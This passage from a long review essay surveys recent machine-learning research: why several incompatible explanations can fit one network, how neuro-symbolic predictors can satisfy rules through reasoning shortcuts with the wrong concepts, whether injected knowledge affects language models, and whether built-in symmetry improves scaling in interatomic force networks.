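Harder tasks reduced the ambiguity without removing it. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They can't search a language model this way, so nobody knows how many explanations it would have. They accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but think anyone who expects this should show why.

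### Matching an algorithm to almost any network

Researchers who use causal abstraction usually assume that the mapping between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations is linear, so that each variable lies along certain directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under four further conditions:

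- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The reason is that the mapping can do the calculation that the researcher attributes to the network. For example, the researcher might hypothesize that one layer of the network that adds x, y and z holds s = x + y. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input (5, 1, 1) from its activations and calculate s = 6. When the researcher swaps this value into a run on (1, 2, 3), the mapping can supply whatever activations make the later layers output 9, so the swap succeeds even if the network never added x to y.

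Training can also find such mappings, at least in some cases. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and then outputs the name of the person who isn't the giver. With a flexible mapping, the results of swaps agreed with this algorithm 100% of the time, even when the model had random weights and couldn't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task.

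Flexible mappings can also erase findings that seemed informative. In a small network that checked whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, linear mappings worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, but flexible mappings worked equally well in all of them. A researcher who had tried only linear mappings might have taken the difference as evidence of where the network makes its comparisons.

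An obvious response is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest language model, the success of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings for this reason. A linear mapping may miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, while a flexible one may find variables that the network doesn't use.

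Testing on new cases offers some protection. A flexible mapping trained on sentences with one set of names did poorly on sentences with other names, which suggests it had memorised facts about the names instead of locating a step in the network's calculation. Even a perfect score on the familiar names would not have revealed this.

### Readable features without learning

Sparse autoencoders raise the same doubt, because they can find readable features in a randomised network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether tokens marked as activating the feature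 had been marked correctly.

The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. For the smaller models, the trained versions scored more clearly above the random ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control experiment that replaced each occurrence of a token with new random numbers.

The control suggests that readable features can come from the input text. A random network still starts from the same numbers each time it receives the word "dog", and its layers may preserve enough of them for an autoencoder to find a "dog" feature. The description of this feature is correct, but it tells us about the text, not about anything the network has learned. Features from the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, whereas features from the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore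 conclude only that the usual scores can't show that sparse autoencoders find learned features, not that the autoencoders fail to find them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, using trained language models but making part of the autoencoder random. In one version, training could turn each dictionary entry by at most about 37° from its random starting direction. Descriptions of this autoencoder's features scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary one, and its reconstructions captured 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85%. It also did about as well in a test of editing single facts, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French.

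However, 37° leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction fell to 58% and the editing score dropped from about 0.73 to about 0.6. So learning the directions helps, but a high score for readable descriptions is poor evidence that the directions are the network's own features.

The same researchers also made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation, which would usually count as a fairly good result. But three of them recovered 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% and the other three still found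 almost none. So a sparse autoencoder can find the true features, but people can't tell from its reconstruction error whether it has.

### What better statistics can fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about five in 100 unrelated measurements will look significant by chance.

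The paper repeats this mistake on purpose with a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations. The probe's success needs a different correction, because random layers can pass on useful information from the words.

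That remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. If b of B random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper used 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted the sentiment of reviews better than guessing would, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.

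*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four faults that researchers often lump together:

| Fault | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The explanation changes with the sample of inputs or the random seed | More data, error bars, correction for many tests |
| Misspecification | No explanation of the permitted kind fits well | Reporting the remaining error, allowing other kinds of explanation |
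| Non-identifiability | A alone and B alone fit equally well | Different experiments, fewer permitted explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment from the activations, so someone concludes that the network computes sentiment | Comparison with random networks, a narrower claim |

Better statistics can fix estimation error and expose many cases of mismatch, but not resolve non-identifiability. Running the two-unit network a million more times would give a more precise measurement of the tie between A and B, but wouldn't break it.

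### How a realist could break the ties

A realist can reply that a tie only shows that researchers haven't asked enough questions. In the two-unit network, the reply succeeds. Suppose X is 0 and someone sets one unit to 1, the value it would have if X were 1. The circuits now give different predictions:

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
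| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units is right every time. The circuits with A alone and B alone each describe part of a single mechanism that has a backup. If some permitted explanation answers every question exactly, asking more questions can only rule out others.

In a large network, it is hard to know which tests to run. A network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs to test, and a backup may involve more than two units or work only for certain inputs. Interchange interventions are a stricter test than removing units, but Méloux and colleagues showed experimentally that several incompatible algorithms can still pass them.

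More interventions also wouldn't solve the problem with flexible mappings, because these can supply the right activations after each swap. Realists need to restrict the mappings for a reason that doesn't depend on the result they hope to find. Testing a mapping on new inputs helps because it limits what the mapping can memorise. Testing it on a random network also helps, because a perfect match there shows that the mapping is too flexible.

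A preference for simpler explanations is the least convincing of these replies. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more unit, and report that simplicity couldn't identify a single explanation in their experiments. In the two-unit network, it counts against the right circuit, which contains both units and is larger than its rivals. Simplicity is a sensible way to choose between explanations that make the same predictions, but it shouldn't replace an experiment that could distinguish between competing explanations.

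### Explanations as tools

Pragmatists doubt that interpretation needs a single answer. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. These describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, and physicists use whichever is convenient. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it helps people predict or control the behaviour they care about. The published reply to Makelov's "interpretability illusion" similarly defended distributed alignment search partly on the grounds that its explanations let people predict and manipulate a model.

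In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a language model. Simple linear probes on the model's activations did better than probes on the autoencoders' features, including on kinds of request absent from the training data. The team then lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, it announced a broader turn to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing a concrete problem, measuring progress on it and trying simple methods first.

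Korznikov and colleagues mention a growing number of other negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. These results matter because a method that reveals the network's own features ought to be useful for something. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so sparse autoencoders might still help find things nobody has thought to look for. A comparison on detecting harmful requests doesn't test this use.

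The pragmatist standard is also harder to meet than it sounds. For someone who only wants to predict the output of the two-unit network, A alone is a perfect explanation. But an engineer who relied on that explanation to stop the network from passing on X would remove A, which achieves nothing. The engineer also needs to know about B. Two explanations can therefore be equally useful for every purpose tested so far and still lead to different decisions when used for a new one.

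*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatists but adds that practical tests also need comparisons with random networks. A probe may detect a property only because of the words in the input, in which case its success isn't evidence that the network has learned to represent that property. Such a probe may be good enough for a filter that blocks harmful requests, but not to support a claim about what the model computes.

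The pragmatists seem right that not every purpose requires a unique explanation of a network. Uniqueness matters when the remaining explanations would lead to different actions. It matters, for example, to an auditor who must make sure that a dangerous behaviour is gone, because an explanation that misses a backup mechanism could make a failed repair look successful.

### Proposed foundations

Several recent papers try to define a good explanation precisely enough for researchers to settle such cases. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Researchers must first state which questions count, what kinds of explanation they permit and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

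L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Suppose X is 1 half the time, and the questions ask equally often for the normal output, the output with A set to 1 and the output with B set to 1. B alone is wrong only when someone sets A to 1 while X is 0. That is half of one third of the cases, so its error is 1/6. A alone also has an error of 1/6, and the two units together have an error of 0.

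If researchers ask only about the normal output, all three circuits have an error of 0, and the proposal requires the researchers to report the tie instead of choosing one circuit. The proposal's weakness is that researchers also choose the questions, so they can leave out those that would count against an explanation they favour, although readers will at least be able to see the omission.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. An explanation of each part must contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. Calling a unit "a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this test. Among the explanations that pass, the proposal prefers the shortest.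 The total cost of an explanation is

length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model's behaviour

Because researchers have full access to the network, Gauderis and colleagues suggest limiting the corrections first and then making the explanation as short as possible.

They would also let researchers first reorganise a network into simpler parts that compute the same function, and then explain those parts. This could reveal structure that spans layers. But in the two-unit network, it could replace A and B with a single copy of X, which would hide the backup from the engineer. The proposal permits measuring faithfulness under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs, which should prevent this, so the choice of questions matters here too.

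In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose four conditions that connect a model to a particular user:

- The user can predict the model's output. Translating the input into the user's terms and predicting the result must give the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
- The model keeps only the information in the input that matters for the task.
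- Its concepts cover the same things as the user's concepts, as "black" and the French "noir" do.
- The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models.

Checking the first condition on every input is usually impossible, since there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of just 10 × 10 pixels. The second condition is meant to make the check manageable by reducing the input to a few relevant concepts. Barbiero and colleagues agree that predicting the output isn't enough. Someone who knows that the output always equals X can predict the two-unit network's output perfectly without knowing about A or B. Their conditions seem most useful for designing readable models, such as concept bottleneck models, and less useful for deciding between two accounts of a trained network's internal steps.

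The surrogate framework requires researchers to acknowledge when their evidence cannot distinguish between explanations, compositionality helps them choose between explanations that are faithful enough, and the symmetries test whether an explanation suits its user. None of the three approaches identifies in advance the interventions that would expose every hidden backup mechanism in a large network.

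A theory of training might give realists an independent reason to restrict their mappings, for example by showing that training produces linear features under certain conditions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* calls for such a theory, which it names learning mechanics, and suggests that it could support mechanistic interpretability. But the proposed theory would mainly describe averages and other broad properties of networks, so it may not determine what each unit does.

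### What would settle the dispute

If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, they differ only in how they describe the network, and researchers can't choose between them by experiment. If they predict different results for some intervention, researchers can carry it out to test them against each other. The practical dispute is therefore about whether researchers can find such interventions in a large network with reasonable effort.

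To make a convincing case for the realists, researchers would first have to fix which mappings and interventions are permitted. Their method would have to recover the mechanism, including any backups, of networks built to a known design, and find no such mechanism in random networks. Separate teams would then apply the method to the same behaviour in a large language model. If the teams reached the same explanation, wording aside, and it correctly predicted the effects of interventions that none of them had tried, it would be hard to maintain that the explanation was just one of many.

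The pragmatists' case would be stronger if the teams kept finding different explanations that passed all the agreed tests, and adding more interventions did not reduce their number. It would also be stronger if simple probes continued to match the more elaborate methods on practical problems, including discovering an unexpected behaviour or removing it completely.

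## Does knowledge put into a network keep its meaning?

Several networks can fit the same piece of knowledge, just as several explanations can fit the same network. A network may satisfy an expert's rule on every example even though the concepts in the rule no longer mean what the expert intended.

This problem is clearest in neuro-symbolic predictors. They combine a neural network, which estimates how likely each concept is to be present in the input, with a fixed rule that turns the concepts into a label. An expert supplies this rule, whereas a concept bottleneck model learns the step from concepts to label during training. Concept bottleneck models also train on examples whose concepts people have labelled, but the examples for neuro-symbolic predictors usually have only final labels, because labelling concepts is expensive.

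DeepProbLog, a well-known system of this kind, calculates the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of concepts that lead to it, much as the semantic loss does for a rule. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2, both are absent with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. Training adjusts the network to make the right labels more likely. The label always follows from the concepts, so the predictor can't break the rule, but the loss doesn't measure whether the concepts are right.

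### Right labels from wrong concepts

Suppose each picture shows two bits, and the rule is y = c₁ XOR c₂. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right:

| True bits | True label | Bits the network reports | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The table covers every possible case, so more data cannot reveal the error. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reasoning shortcut. The labels are accurate and comply with the rule, but the concepts have the wrong meaning.

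The main example is the driving rule, which requires a car to stop for both pedestrians and red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should. But suppose engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road. If the network then classifies a pedestrian as a red light and detects no pedestrian, the ambulance will go under the new rule.

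The shortcut does harm even if the rule never changes. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that the light was red. A verifier could prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is active, but the proof wouldn't apply to real pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts don't matter to someone who only wants accurate labels under the original rule. But such a person has less reason to use named concepts.

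### Counting the shortcuts

Let g be the true concepts, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule. A reasoning shortcut is a relabelling α that changes at least one combination of concepts but leaves the rule's output the same:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

If M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, the network can map each of them to any of the M, which gives Mᴹ possible mappings. For XOR, two combinations give 0 and two give 1, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the driving rule also has a concept for green lights, and only one of the eight combinations allows the car to go, the other seven can be mapped in 7⁷ ways, so there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

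Marconato and colleagues identify four things that determine the number of shortcuts: the rule, the combinations in the data, the range of networks that training can produce, and the loss. The rule y = 2c₁ + c₂ has no shortcuts because each combination gives a different label. For XOR, making the network read each bit separately reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, the flip in the table.

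If no shortcuts remain, a network that predicts the labels perfectly must also have the right concepts. This theorem assumes that the input determines the true concepts and that each combination of concepts determines one label. It also assumes that when a network spreads probability across combinations with different labels, its prediction becomes less certain, which is true of DeepProbLog. The theorem applies to networks that fit unlimited data perfectly, so it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a network.

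A related result applies to limited data when the same network reads each part of the input separately, such as each digit in a sum of two handwritten digits. If 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different labels, then a low enough error on the labels guarantees a low error on the digits. Addition meets this condition, but XOR does not, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0.

The proof relies on such doubles turning up in the data. A benchmark called MNIST-Half leaves most of them out and trains on only four sums:

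0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 4 = 6

The network can now read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right.

### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, April 2026) treats the meaning of each network output as an unknown and the rules as equations. A task has no shortcuts if the equations have only one solution. Suppose four outputs should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules are that the outer two add up to 3 and so do the inner two. The first output can be any of the four numbers, which fixes the last, and the remaining two numbers can go in the middle in either order. That gives eight solutions, and the seven unintended ones are shortcuts.

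Takemura and colleagues prove that if each value belongs to exactly one output, swapping two values in a shortcut-free task never gives another solution. But a task can pass this check and still have a shortcut. Suppose three outputs take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 gives another solution.

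Probably no fast method can check every task for shortcuts, because deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Still, a logic solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, though it stopped after finding 10,000 solutions. When each value could be used only once, two of the eight tasks had no shortcuts. A driving task had at least 10,000, but it was tested on a few made-up examples instead of its dataset, and the full data might rule out some of those shortcuts.

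They also tried removing shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. MNIST-Half needed one such fix. The driving task needed a fix for each of its 21 outputs, so someone would have had to define every concept by hand. The procedure failed on another driving task with 21 outputs, which is odd because fixing a different output at each step should always succeed within 21 steps.

### When training misses the intended concepts

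A rule helps only if training finds the solution the expert had in mind. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) removed the labels from every handwritten 6 and replaced them with the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s, by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9.

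The semantic loss, which rewards a network for making a rule likely to hold, led to this result. The network avoided "9" for all of the upside-down 6s but recognised none of the upright ones. The rule can teach the concept, though. DeepStochLog recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and the researchers' own method recognised 92.3%.

Takemura and Inoue also added sums to MNIST-Half and measured how many of the digits 0 to 4 each method read correctly:

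| Method | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A shortcut would produce the 41.1% figure. Any network that fits the original sums must read 0 and 1 correctly, and these digits make up 41% of the test pictures. Both shortcuts misread every 2, 3 and 4. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 to the original sums leaves only the correct reading, which NeurASP mostly learned.

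For the two lowest rows, training seems to have failed to fit the sums, a failure that counting shortcuts can't predict. A network would score 19.1% by calling every picture a 0, and 0.2% is too low for any network that fits even the first sum. Takemura and Inoue instead describe these methods as struggling to escape shortcuts.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, as when training a concept bottleneck model, but partial labels may not be enough. In the worst case, a flexible network could learn the right concepts for every labelled combination and still use a shortcut for the rest.

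Training on several tasks at once can rule out shortcuts that work for only one of them, but each task needs its own labels. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Reading 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4 gives the right sums. If the network must also predict whether the first digit is larger, that reading fails, but 3, 6, 4 and 1 still works. They say that replacing the comparison with the product leaves only the correct digits. But a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Excluding every shortcut in this example takes the sum, the comparison and the product together.

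Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the picture from the reported concepts. This discourages the first network from giving two different digits the same name, because the second network couldn't then redraw both correctly. The first network can still swap names, as in the reading 3, 6, 1 and 4. Someone could correct swapped names after training with a few labelled pictures, as long as no two digits share a name. Redrawing a street scene is much harder, since the network would have to separate the pedestrian from everything else in the picture.

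Prototypes need only a few labelled examples. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the average of the lists for a concept's labelled examples is that concept's prototype. The method classifies a new picture by its distance from each prototype. If there are two concepts and the squared distances from their prototypes are 1 and 3, the first concept gets a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or about 0.88. The method assumes that pictures of the same concept end up close together.

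*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared these remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, in which a network learns to add digits from a limited set of pairs. The table shows the F1 score for the digits, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the network finds most examples of each digit and rarely mistakes other digits for it. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

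| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | None |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | A second network |
| Reward for using all concepts evenly | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | Very little |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 | Labelling many pictures |
| All three of these | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 | All of these costs |
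| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 | One labelled picture per digit |

Prototypes did well with all three systems. DeepProbLog reached only 0.55 with an ordinary network pretrained on the same ten labelled pictures and more than 150 altered copies, so the pictures alone don't account for the advantage.

The method performed worse when some concepts had no labelled example. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog with prototypes scored 0.94 when every concept had an example, 0.65 when one concept had none and 0.42 when two had none.

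The results on real driving pictures were much worse. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 pictures with 21 concepts each, and the F1 score rose from 0.08 to 0.16. The scores varied by about 0.15 between runs, so this gain is uncertain. Handwritten digits are easy to group by appearance, but the reasons for stopping a car can look very different from one street to the next.

### Networks that report their uncertainty

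If removing the shortcuts is impractical, a predictor can at least indicate which concepts they affect. A method called bears trains several networks to predict the same labels from different concepts, then averages their outputs. In the driving example, one network may classify pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite. The average then has low confidence for both concepts but high confidence for green lights, which every network identifies correctly.

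This doesn't make the concepts correct, and it requires training about 5 to 10 networks. But experts can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label, and Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than using an ordinary predictor's uncertainty.

Ordinary predictors tend to be confident even when their concepts are wrong, partly because most of them treat concepts as independent. As in the semantic loss, this penalises justified uncertainty. For the bits (1, 0) and the XOR rule, a network that accounts for the flip should give a probability of ½ to (1, 0) and ½ to (0, 1). If each bit independently had a probability of ½, all four pairs would get ¼, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the label would be right only half the time. The NeSyDM method avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones, and it needs only one network.

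### Random knowledge in language models

A neuro-symbolic predictor at least has to obey its rule, but when knowledge is added to a language model, it can be unclear whether the content of that knowledge has any effect. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that look up the people, places or things in a text and add facts about them from a database. For a sentence about Grumpy Cat, the added fact might be that Grumpy Cat is a cat.

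They replaced the matching facts with randomly chosen ones, both in training and in testing, and kept everything else the same. Across 12 datasets, random knowledge did about as well as matching knowledge. In some experiments they also added random numbers in place of any facts. These are typical F1 scores, out of 100:

| Model and task | Matching knowledge | Random knowledge | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
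| K-BERT, finding medical terms | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| ERNIE, classifying people and things | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| LUKE, answering questions | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

The random versions show that the facts supplied at this stage did not cause ERNIE's original two-point lead over BERT, a similar model without the added knowledge. This comparison serves the same purpose as testing an interpretation method on a randomised network.

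The experiment covers only fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. ERNIE and LUKE had already been given knowledge about people and things in their original training, which may explain why supplying it again during fine-tuning made so little difference. Fu and colleagues note that adding knowledge during the original training has had some success.

They suspected that the databases were too large and complicated for the models to use, so they tried a much smaller hierarchy of concepts, in which Grumpy Cat is a cat and a cat is an animal. On FewRel, a test of recognising relations between things in a text, BERT scored 84.89 without any concepts, 87.34 with matching ones and 83.43 with random ones, as we would expect if the model used their content. On the task of classifying people and things, the difference was only 0.38 points, less than the variation between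 runs.

The main results come from BERT and RoBERTa, which are tiny compared with current language models, so the results are weak evidence about those newer models. In one small test, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 88% to 92% with the concept hierarchy. That test did not include random concepts for comparison, so it can't show whether the hierarchy's content caused the improvement.

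## Does built-in knowledge still help with more data and compute?

Even knowledge that keeps its meaning may stop being worth the effort once a network has enough data to learn it by itself. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that this is what usually happens in AI. Researchers build in what they know about a problem, and it helps at first. But as computing gets cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, such as search and learning, win by a wide margin. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat programs designed around human understanding of the game, and similar reversals happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

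In its strongest form, the bitter lesson applies even to correct knowledge. Built-in knowledge stays fixed while computing power keeps growing. It also tends to make a method more complicated, which can make the extra power harder to use. And it can set a limit that no amount of data removes. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a network that models each atom using only its nearest neighbours, and so can't represent more complex interactions however long it trains. By this argument, the advantage of built-in knowledge should shrink and eventually reverse as data and computing power grow.

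### A lower curve or a steeper one

A network's error often falls with the amount of computation C used in training according to a power law:

error = F · C^(−γ)

Here F is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. If built-in knowledge halves F but doesn't change γ, the error is half as large for any amount of computation. A network without the knowledge can match that error by using 2^(1/γ) times as much computation, which is 16 times as much if γ is 0.25. So the knowledge isn't worth building in if it makes training take 20 times as much computation. But if the knowledge raises γ from 0.25 to 0.35, its relative advantage grows by about 26% with every tenfold increase in computation, and will eventually outweigh any fixed increase in the computation needed for training.

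Forces between atoms are a good test case because the datasets are large and the symmetry is exact: when a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step and repeating. Quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces are slow, so researchers train networks to approximate them. Equivariant networks have the rotational symmetry built in, while unconstrained networks have to learn it.

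### The evidence in 2024

AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to, was a prominent success for the unconstrained approach. Its designers trained it on randomly rotated copies of the examples, a form of data augmentation, instead of using equivariant layers.

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an equivariant transformer and an ordinary one to predict how rigid objects move and collide, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations. Error fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.236 for the equivariant network and 0.268 for the ordinary one, a difference within the margin of error. The equivariant network's error was about half as large at every amount of compute, so building in symmetry reduced the error but didn't make it fall faster as compute grew.

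By these figures, the ordinary network needed about 13 times as many operations to catch up. But Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same nominal operation count could differ tenfold in training time. If the equivariant network were slower by that full factor, the ordinary network would need only about 1.3 times as many hours to catch up. On small datasets, the ordinary network did equally well with data augmentation, as long as it trained for thousands of passes through the data.

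### Evidence for a steeper curve

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four architectures on 34 million examples of molecules in a single pass through the data. All four architectures repeatedly update the representation of each atom using information from its neighbours.

| Architecture | Geometry it uses | Data exponent | Model-size exponent | Compute exponent | Computation needed to halve the error |
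|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (unconstrained) | Raw directions between atoms | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 132 times as much |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Finer directional patterns that rotate with the molecule | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

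The last column follows from the compute exponents, which also imply that eSEN's relative advantage over the plain network grows 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in computation. The architectures ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in hours on identical hardware instead of operations. There was also a large gap between eSEN and the plain network on a more varied set of molecules.

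This is good evidence that architecture can change the exponent, but weaker evidence that symmetry is the reason. EGNN respects rotation as exactly as eSEN does, yet its compute exponent is much closer to the plain network's. GemNet-OC beats EGNN even though it uses only distances and angles. Allowing eSEN to represent finer patterns also raised its exponent, although the coarser version was just as symmetric. The amount of geometric detail a network can represent seems to matter most, and equivariant layers are one way to provide it.

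In another experiment, they made the plain network almost equivariant after training by averaging its predictions over random rotations. This barely reduced the error, stopped helping after about 32 rotations and left the exponent for model size unchanged. This also suggests that the plain network did not do worse mainly because it failed to respect rotation, since averaging should then have fixed much of the problem.

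### A symmetry penalty in place of a symmetric architecture

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried teaching the plain network about rotation with a soft constraint. For each molecule x with correct answer y, they drew five random rotations g₁ to g₅ and added this to the loss:

penalty = (1/5) Σ loss( f(φ(gᵢ)x), ψ(gᵢ)y )

As before, φ rotates the input and ψ rotates the output. The penalty made the network's error fall slightly faster with more data, but the compute exponent stayed at about 0.14. Each training step also took six times as much computation, because the network processed the original molecule and five rotated ones. With that exponent, a sixfold waste of computation raises the error by about 29%.

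A penalty can be more useful if it applies to a network's activations. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a small second network T to predict how a transformer's activations h should change when the molecule rotates. The penalty is

‖h(φ(g)x) − T(g, h(x))‖²

For networks trained on a million molecules, the average force error was 255 meV/Å with the penalty and 600 meV/Å with data augmentation alone. When training was brief and used four million molecules, larger networks did better than smaller ones with the penalty, but worse with augmentation alone.

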